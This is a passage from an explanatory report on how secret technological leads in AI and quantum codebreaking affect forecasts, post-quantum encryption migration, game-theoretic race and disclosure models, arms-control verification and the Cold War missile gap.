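The manuscripts proved that OpenAI had a lead over the public frontier, but they did not show how long it had lasted. The model might have been able to solve the problems for weeks or months before the company posted anything. Such a lead is also unusually easy to prove in mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without having the model. They could not check a claim about a secret military planning system in the same way.

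In a case from cryptography, a finding made with the help of AI went unpublished for at least four weeks. An Anthropic researcher, helped by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was one of nine candidates that the US standards agency NIST had advanced to the third round of a competition on 14 May 2026. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, the date on its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which says that the company had told HAWK's designers in June. Żarski and colleagues report that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

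The attack was therefore secret for at least four weeks, during which most outsiders would have thought HAWK safer than it was. Anthropic also gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. A government can learn about a company's lead before the public does, even if it has no secret laboratory ahead of the company.

The effect of such leads on AI forecasts depends on how soon the forecaster expects a breakthrough. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that what he calls "minimal AGI", a basic form of artificial general intelligence, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. If that probability were spread evenly over the remaining 13 months, each month would add five percentage points, so a three-month hidden lead would make a difference of 15 points. Legg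 may already have allowed for his own company's unreleased models, which most forecasters cannot see.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait, though for a more demanding milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction. A company's lead of a few months would barely affect these dates.

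A forecaster who follows only companies in effect assumes that no secret state project is ahead of them. This is reasonable for general AI capability, because a state would struggle to hide a cluster with even a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest known site. The assumption would fail if a government took control of a leading company's models and stopped it from publishing. The most advanced work would continue in the same buildings, but forecasters would no longer see releases or research results.

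### Planning for the cost of being late

Organisations can protect themselves from quantum codebreaking without predicting when it will become possible. Post-quantum encryption is already available, so the decision is how quickly to adopt it. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently.

Michele Mosca, one of the survey's authors, proposed a simple test that allows for the danger that spies will store messages now and decrypt them later. An organisation has a problem if

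shelf life + migration time > time until the threat

where shelf life is the number of years its data must stay secret and migration time is the number of years it needs to change its encryption. Take a hospital that must protect records for ten years and needs five years to change its systems. The last records it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until 15 years from now. If a codebreaking machine arrives in 12 years, everything the hospital sends from the end of the second year until the migration finishes will be exposed too soon.

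A hidden lead shortens the time until the threat arrives. If the hospital expected a public machine in 16 years, it would appear to have a year to spare, but a secret programme two years ahead would leave it a year late. An agency whose secrets must last 25 years is already late under any forecast that puts the machine less than 25 years away, even if it could change its encryption tomorrow, so a hidden lead does not affect its decision. Estimating secret progress therefore matters most to organisations close to the boundary between being on time and being late.

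Large potential damage can also make a precise forecast unnecessary. Suppose finishing a year earlier would cost an organisation $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if a machine arrived during that year. Finishing early would save money on average if the chance of arrival in that year were above 2%, so the organisation would not need to decide whether the chance was 10% or 13%.

Hurrying to adopt the new encryption also has risks, because it may have flaws. An organisation that had rushed to adopt HAWK would have had to replace it after July 2026. In December, DiMolfetta and Dille reported in *Post-post-quantum encryption?* on research suggesting that AI might break some other post-quantum algorithms, although the findings do not threaten current systems. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the changeover, which combine old and new encryption so that an attacker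 has to break both.

### Whether deadlines reveal secret knowledge

Governments have set dates for this migration, and some observers treat an early date as a sign that intelligence agencies know something the public does not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reported that President Trump signed an order on 22 June 2026 that brought the American timetable forward. Agencies must protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST's previous timetable discouraged the old algorithms after 2030 but did not ban them until after 2035.

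The official explanation was public progress. A White House fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive refers to "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) adds that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to read later. These statements don't show whether officials also had a classified reason, because they would have cited the public ones either way. The NSA's leaked guide, for example, let staff acknowledge a change in outlook only if it came from open research.

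The timing fits the public explanation well, because the order came four months after the new RSA estimate and less than three months after Google's elliptic-curve paper. In July 2025, before either appeared, the Pentagon had said publicly that quantum computers were at least ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service. The published results were enough to change the government's mind, although a secret discovery could also have done so.

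Other governments had chosen similar dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to carry out the main migration work by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to ITPro's *Google just revised its ‘Q-Day’ timeline*. Canada's deadline for high-priority federal systems is the end of 2031, and the European Union's for critical infrastructure is the end of 2030. Britain and Canada share intelligence closely with the United States, so their dates are not fully independent evidence. But the EU's date is just as early, and many of its members don't have that access.

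Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* notes that the order's inventory and planning rules exclude the systems that hold military and intelligence secrets. If secret alarm had driven the order, those systems should have had the most urgent dates. The NSA's separate rules require new national security systems to be quantum-safe by January 2027, but as of May 2026 the agency still expected the whole transition to take until 2035. It could be moving faster in secret, though it would be hard to replace equipment across the armed forces without suppliers knowing.

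A migration deadline also does not reliably show when a government expects a code-breaking quantum computer. By Mosca's test, a government that must keep data secret for ten years and expects such a machine in 2040 should finish migrating by 2030. A government that expects one in 2031 but has only short-lived secrets could choose the same date. The later American deadline for signatures need not reflect a different forecast either, because a spy cannot use a future machine to forge a signature today, and Żarski and colleagues find that signatures are harder to replace than key exchange.

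Under Bayes' rule, an early deadline should only slightly raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the government has alarming secret evidence. Suppose that estimate starts at 10%. If the government would set a 2030 deadline 90% of the time with such evidence and 60% of the time without it, the deadline raises the estimate to 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

An organisation can still announce a deadline before it publishes the research that helps explain it. In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for its own migration to post-quantum encryption, and later that month it published its new elliptic-curve estimate. It had known about the more efficient attack for months. Google gave general reasons for the date, including progress in hardware, error correction and estimates for factoring. Outsiders could have guessed that it had unpublished results, but they could not have worked out from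 the date that the advance was in elliptic-curve attacks or how large it was. ITPro presented 2029 as the year when quantum computers might break encryption, although it was Google's deadline for completing its migration.

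## What formal models say about secrecy in technology races

Rival governments are as uncertain about hidden progress as forecasters are, but their guesses can change the outcome, because a government that thinks it is losing may spend more or take more risks. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. They specify what each player can do, knows and wants, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. They can isolate the effect of secrecy by changing only what the players know.

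### Two teams racing to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

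A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows even its own capability, neither has a reason to lower its safety level. A team that lowered it by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But the team already wins half the time, and each of those wins would become one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Both teams choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

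If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half that capability. Stronger teams are therefore more careful, and disasters happen mainly when both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster in the model is one in three.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The other team could overtake only by dropping its own safety level to zero, which would make disaster certain and so be no better than losing. The average risk rises to five in twelve, or about 42%. Two pairs of teams show how much the effect of disclosure varies:

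| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

Disclosure reduces the risk whenever the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all possible pairs. It still raises the average risk because safety has a maximum, which a leader reaches when it is ahead by 1. A larger lead adds no further safety to offset the danger of close races. Without that maximum, the average risk in this example would be the same with or without disclosure.

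Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that more information increases the danger, but their results support this only in some cases. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams' capabilities are public. They therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

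The model does not cover spying by one side alone, but the example can be extended to show that secret intelligence can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which team has it. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, and one secretly learns the other's. If the stronger team is the spy, it can raise its safety level from 0.6 to almost 0.7 and still win, so the risk falls from 40% to about 30%. If the weaker team is the spy, it can win by cutting its safety level from 0.5 to just under 0.4, and the risk rises to about 60%.

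### How luck changes the effect of disclosure

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They keep the choice between safety and speed but have two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

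Luck makes close races less dangerous because a state gains less by cutting corners on safety. If two states know that they are exactly equal and their enmity is 1, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1, where a higher *m* means that luck matters less. They are completely safe when *m* is 2, but their safety level is only 1/3 when *m* is 6 and 1/10 when *m* is 20.

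Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that the risk is usually lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Disclosure increases the risk only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, this happens once *m* exceeds 6. The increase may be small. At the same settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public.

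In both models, the risk is lowest, or at least no higher, when states do not know even their own capabilities. This is of little practical use because a government cannot easily remain ignorant of what its own laboratories can do.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser to cause one too, the risk rises in all three information cases. Being cautious still slows a state down, but it now prevents only part of the danger.

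They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear. If they are right, publishing the same information could make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end. They acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, so a government could not easily tell when to stop publishing.

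### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A state that wants to slow down may care more about whether a rival will slow down too than about the rival's capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, which they say could also represent countries. Each firm advances a dangerous technology at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. This danger ends once both have stopped.

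If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology had frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

In the model, secrecy is a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before the other followed. In one numerical example, a continuing race leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time, here called a year. Slow detection alone does little harm in this example, because if each firm is certain that the other is rational, they can get stuck in an endless race only if the average delay is more than 15 years.

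Distrust does much more. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be irrational and never stop. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational, their formulas give these results for two firms that are in fact both rational:

| Average delay | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Three years | They stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| One year | They always race until disaster |
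| Six months | The chance that they race until disaster is at most 97% |
| None | The chance that they race until disaster is at most 32% |

If firms learn that a rival has stopped after one year instead of three, the good outcome, an arrangement to stop together, no longer holds. The shorter delay means a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. With an even shorter delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

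Transparency can therefore partly replace trust when one firm has to stop first, but firms that plan to stop together need more trust as transparency increases. The 8% in this example is low because disaster comes so quickly and does so much harm that even a small chance of avoiding it is valuable. It is not an estimate of how much trust real companies or states would need.

### When a pause is rational

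Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when pausing work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, would be in a state's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, so it can be far worse than losing to a rival.

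The model has four possible situations. If *C* is low, both states race. If *C* is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does. At values in between, two equal states each make the choice they expect the other to make. Unequal states may also choose differently, with the leader pausing while the laggard races to catch up.

The boundaries depend on a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. For two equal states that each want to win outright, the formulas give these values:

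| Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause becomes stable | Pausing becomes best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Moderate uncertainty thus widens the range in which a pause is rational. Roussel and colleagues explain this as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but their equations don't include that possibility. One of the two states always wins, and σ affects only how much the winner depends on luck. σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, *m*, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10 and σ = 0.2 to *m* = 5. The result resembles the earlier finding that states take fewer risks when luck matters more.

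Doubt about feasibility would not have the same effect. Suppose the technology is possible with probability *q* and that nothing happens if it is impossible. Then *q* reduces the expected benefits and dangers of racing by the same proportion, so the better choice stays the same. Such doubt favours a pause only if racing does harm even when the technology is impossible, for example by wasting money.

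"Pause" is also too strong a word for what happens in the model. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. The model is therefore better evidence for slow, careful development than for a lasting ban.

### Choosing what to disclose

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what the players know, but real laboratories choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models that choice for two firms. The firms must solve a difficult first stage before they can develop a product in the second. Working on the first stage costs money, and neither firm knows whether it can be solved. A firm that solves it can announce the result and collect a reward, such as a patent, but its rival can then start on the second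 stage too. If the firm keeps the result secret, it can work on the second stage alone but may have to share the reward.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm announces an early success but hides a late one, and it gives up if it goes long enough without succeeding. A firm benefits from hiding a late success because its rival is becoming discouraged and may soon leave the race.

A rival's silence also discourages a firm. Suppose each firm starts with a 50% belief that the first stage is solvable, and that a solvable stage would take one firm two years on average. After a year of failure, a firm's belief would fall to about 38%. If it also knew that its rival would have announced a success, the rival's silence would lower its belief further, to about 27%. Once rivals start hiding successes, the firm learns much less from silence, though it still suggests that the rival hasn't finished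 the second stage.

This model fits quantum computing better than the accident models do, because a codebreaking machine poses no obvious risk of an AI-style disaster that would harm both its owner and everyone else. But it does not explain the secrecy that Scott Aaronson predicted for quantum attack research. He expected researchers to stop publishing as codebreaking came closer, whereas in the model they hide results while the rest of the field is losing hope. An intelligence agency also has little to gain from a patent, and if the first stage has no reward of its own, the model's condition for disclosure no longer holds.

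States may also conceal weapons to strengthen their position in negotiations. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states prefer to keep their military capabilities private for this reason, even though secrecy makes war more likely.

The race and disclosure models include different kinds of uncertainty:

| Model | Rival's position | Rival's intentions | Whether the technology is possible |
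|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Varies from unknown to public | Known | Certain |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Varies from unknown to public | Known | Certain |
| Fudenberg and Koh | News of a stop may arrive late | Rival may never stop | Certain |
| Roussel and colleagues | Known | Known | Certain in the equations |
| Song and Zhao | Firms can hide a success | Known | Uncertain |

Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about a rival's position for future work. They expect this uncertainty to make a pause more stable, citing Armstrong and colleagues, but Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it could make a pause either more or less stable.

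### Why inspections can make a state less secure

States could escape a dangerous race by agreeing to limit it and checking each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom do this, because a state could prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own state in a war, such as where a base is vulnerable. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state too weak.

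Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. Without inspections, the watching state relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheater gains by arming successfully rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

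Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 9, and the agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least 39%. If satellites and spies would detect cheating only 10% of the time, the expected loss is 3.8, so the state cheats. Inspections could raise the chance of detection, but the information they reveal might shift the military balance so far that one side refuses them or breaks the agreement to exploit what it has learned. In some cases, no level of inspection satisfies both states.

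Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features of a technology that make this trade-off better or worse. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely they have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets they might see. A study of 24 military technologies produced this pattern:

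| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on distant or limited monitoring |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". General-purpose AI seems to belong there. The same model can write commercial software and plan military operations, and the Pentagon now runs companies' models on its classified networks. An inspector checking what a data centre was doing might see both business secrets and military work.

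### Whether the trade-off is manageable for AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but they are more hopeful about it for superintelligence. Calls for an American race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if both assumptions hold, a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the AI or destroy democracy in the winning country. Each state would therefore rather hold back if it believed the other would too.

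Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, assuming their table is read in the way that matches their text. Let *x* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*x* on average and racing is worth 1 + *x*, so a state should hold back if *x* is at least one in nine. This is why they think that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of confidence would be enough.

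Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than ordinary AI. It would need the largest data centres, so it should be recognisable, and the economy would not yet depend on an unfinished system. States could protect other secrets by keeping these training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

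This argument is weakest where it claims that a superintelligence project would look different from civilian work. Companies already use the largest data centres to train commercial models, and the same training run could serve customers, a defence ministry and an attempt at superintelligence. Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting the size of training runs whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have less need to judge intentions, but states would have to restrict a profitable industry, including their own companies.

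A deeper objection, made in an article in War on the Rocks, is that some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side's acceptance that neither can escape the other's weapons. States might have no similar reason to hold back if the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly. Katzke and Futerman also assume a decisive advantage for the winner, so the disagreement is about whether governments would fear the dangers of winning as much as they wanted that advantage.

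### The trade-off for quantum computers

Quantum computing meets only one of Vaynman and Volpe's two conditions. A large quantum computer built to simulate chemicals could also run Shor's algorithm, so its hardware would not reveal its purpose. But few organisations have such machines and little of the economy depends on them. Quantum computing therefore resembles nuclear technology more than general-purpose AI, and states might in principle accept close inspections.

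For codebreaking, however, inspections would reveal that a state has a working machine, and the machine's value depends on keeping that secret. A warship is still useful after a rival has counted it, but a codebreaking machine's targets would change their encryption if they knew about it. A state with such a machine would therefore have a strong reason to refuse inspections, even if they revealed nothing else.

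Coe and Vaynman's condition also makes an agreement without inspections look unlikely, because outsiders would probably not detect a quantum computer that fits in one laboratory. But states need an agreement on quantum codebreaking less than one on AI, since each can protect itself by adopting post-quantum encryption without its rivals' cooperation.

A quantum navigation sensor inside a submarine would be difficult to inspect without exposing the submarine, so the trade-off between inspection and secrecy could be severe even if the sensor itself does little harm.

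### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because information refers to different things in the two models. Players in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are, which can frighten them into cutting corners on safety, whereas players in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped, which can reassure them. A government could act on both findings by keeping its technical progress secret while making it easy to confirm that it had stopped a dangerous project, but only if it could prove that it had stopped without revealing its progress.

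The models also differ in how danger arises. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger ends when both firms stop. They calculate that if it continued after that, making the technology more dangerous could prolong the race, because firms already facing a high risk of collapse would have less to protect. They also expect different results if a firm could restart after stopping, as a real laboratory usually could.

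Uncertainty about intentions does not always make agreement harder. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by political change inside a country, such as a new leader, can help make arms control possible. The model in *Racing to Ruin* cannot capture that effect because its firms have a fixed character.

No model can establish how much two actual governments fear each other, how bad they think a disaster would be or how much AI research depends on luck. Researchers choose these values, and moderate changes can reverse the advice. Historical examples help only a little, because researchers usually decide afterwards how decisive a past race was and how hostile the rivals were. A government is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders have to win elections every four years, which could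 lead them to race when the country as a whole would be safer waiting.

Several models also have more than one equilibrium. Two states with the same information and interests might both stop or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do, and the equations do not determine those expectations.

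## How rival states have acted on what they could not see

Historical records sometimes show what rival governments expected of each other, which game theorists have to assume. The best-documented case is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when many American leaders believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The CIA has since released about 200 documents on it, so historians can compare what officials believed with what was true and with what they bought in the meantime.

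### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had to guess how many missiles would follow, and their figures fell sharply over four years. In the table below, the first two figures come from an internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The third comes from the State Department's edition of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), and the last from a 1963 estimate that the State Department also published.

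| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place, 75 to 125 expected by mid-1963 |
| October 1963 | 105 to 120 launchers in place |

The 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least five times too high. According to the CIA review, even the range of 10 to 25 proved somewhat high.

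Analysts could follow Soviet test flights but could not see whether factories were producing missiles in quantity or crews were deploying them. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the missile too dangerous to leave out. The estimators had also decided that deployment was possible even without firm evidence of it, which was reasonable because they would have missed most launch sites. But they mistakenly based their estimates on what they thought the Soviet Union could build and ought to want.

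Self-interest also raised estimates of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that in 1960 the US Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. All three had the same evidence, but the Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, estimated the ICBM force more accurately. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the higher figures by announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

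Better evidence came in August 1960, when the first fully successful American spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. More followed in the spring of 1961, when Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. They had confirmed three launch complexes, all still under construction, and suspected two more. A complex typically had eight launchers, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes. If analysts could see a random half of them, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500.

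The Air Force still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers, partly because it took Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of strength. Fifty launchers would have needed only six or seven complexes, and about half of those could have been out of view. The search was therefore much stronger evidence against the old estimate than against the Air Force's new one. The Air Force also predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963, roughly twice as many as analysts counted that October.

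### What the United States bought in the meantime

After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for long-range attack, according to Bird and Bird. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961) records that within days of taking office he ordered faster work on the whole missile programme, including Polaris, a missile that submarines launch from underwater.

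In March, six months before the intelligence agencies corrected their estimate, *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961) asked for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19. Each carried 16 missiles, so the ten extra submarines added 160 launchers when the Soviet Union had at most about 25 ICBM launchers. Kennedy also wanted to double the production capacity for Minuteman, the Air Force's silo-based missile. He described this as insurance and accepted that the extra capacity might never be needed.

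His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he found within about three weeks of taking office that the gap was in America's favour. If so, the administration expanded its missile forces after McNamara had stopped believing that the Soviet Union was ahead. But McNamara probably remembered the early evidence as firmer than it was. In mid-February Kent was still writing that nobody knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and the official estimate did not fall until September.

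The correction did not reverse the build-up. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines with another 656 launchers, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). McNamara had resisted demands for 10,000 Minutemen from the general in charge of the nuclear bombers and missiles, and for 3,000 from the head of the Air Force.

McNamara arrived at the figure of 1,000 missiles by estimating how many the Soviet Union could build over the seven years an American programme would take. The Soviet Union built fewer than he allowed for, and he told the National Security Archive interviewer that the resulting American surplus eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up. Satellites could correct the count of existing missiles but could not show what Soviet leaders would decide to build later. A government that plans for everything its rival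 could do is likely to buy too much, even if it can see all the rival's present forces.

Buying too many missiles was not necessarily irrational, since having too few might have been far worse. But Kennedy's insurance carried a risk that ordinary insurance does not, because the rival could see the purchase and respond to it.

Governments sometimes underestimate hidden programmes rather than overreact to them. Western states did this with the Soviet biological weapons programme for years, and began no comparable build-up of their own. Soviet officials denied having biological weapons at all, whereas Khrushchev advertised his missiles and hid only their number. A partly visible programme may alarm a rival more than a completely hidden one. However, the two cases differ in more than secrecy, because Western states had chosen to abandon biological weapons.

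President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. His restraint avoided provoking Moscow, but it left his analysts without photographs when they most needed them.

### When better observation helped

In the 1960s American analysts could not tell whether a new Soviet defence system, which they called Tallinn, was meant to shoot down aircraft, missiles or both. The State Department's history of the period describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, used this doubt to argue for a full American missile defence. Further intelligence showed that Tallinn was weak and no major threat to American missiles, which removed one argument for a large defence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara still announced a small one in 1967, mainly to defend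 against China.

Observation made more difference in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements that limited their missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites, to check compliance. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide what the other needed to see.

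Satellites were only one reason for the agreements. Both governments wanted to limit costs, and the Soviet Union had by then caught up in missile numbers. The limits covered only what satellites could count, and both sides went on fitting more warheads to each missile, which no satellite could see.

### The American assumption about Chinese quantum computers

American officials now have a similar problem with Chinese quantum computing. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025), the Commission assumes that China is aggressively pursuing a cryptographically relevant quantum computer and is hiding where its most advanced work takes place and how far it has got.

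The Commission's evidence concerns China's motives, resources and secrecy. The state concentrates money and researchers on a few approaches, and its laboratories have close links to military procurement. The technology companies Alibaba and Baidu have closed their quantum laboratories, and the Commission says the government reportedly pressed private firms to do so to centralise control. Chinese institutions share little data, and outsiders have not confirmed many of their results. This evidence makes a secret programme plausible but does not show that such a programme is ahead of published work.

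The Chinese quantum computers that outsiders know about are far too small for codebreaking. Zuchongzhi-3, a superconducting machine, has 105 qubits, and the neutral-atom machine Hanyuan-1 has 100. The smallest neutral-atom design for breaking elliptic-curve encryption needs almost 12,000 qubits. The Commission also says that Chinese quantum computers depend heavily on imported cooling, optical and control equipment, which would make it harder to build a much larger one unnoticed.

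The Commission recommends that Congress adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, covering cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It asks for significant funding, without naming a sum, and for new laboratories, fabrication plants, training programmes and a national institute for quantum software. It urges speed mainly because whoever first builds a codebreaking machine could gain an irreversible advantage.

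This reasoning resembles that of the missile estimators, who were right that a failed search proved little. The same is true of quantum laboratories, which satellites would probably miss. But treating secrecy itself as a sign of progress is dangerous. Anyone who assumes concealment expects to find nothing, so finding nothing can never count against the assumption. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the NSA, which will neither confirm nor deny a codebreaking programme, each country could race to match a machine the other has not built.

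The Commission does present the claim openly as an assumption, and it warns that Chinese secrecy could lead others to misjudge both China's capabilities and its intentions. Waiting for proof could also mean finding out too late. But this argument supports post-quantum encryption, which the Commission also wants to fund, better than it supports the 2030 race. Encryption protects new American messages whether or not China has a codebreaking machine, while an American machine would not stop a Chinese one from reading them. The race therefore has to be justified by what the machine would do for American intelligence or science.

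An exaggerated estimate of Chinese quantum computing could also last longer than the belief in a missile gap did. Satellite images ended that belief by showing how few launch sites the Soviet Union had, but they cannot show how many qubits a computer has. A correction would more likely have to come from a human source such as Penkovskiy.

### How China has responded to the United States

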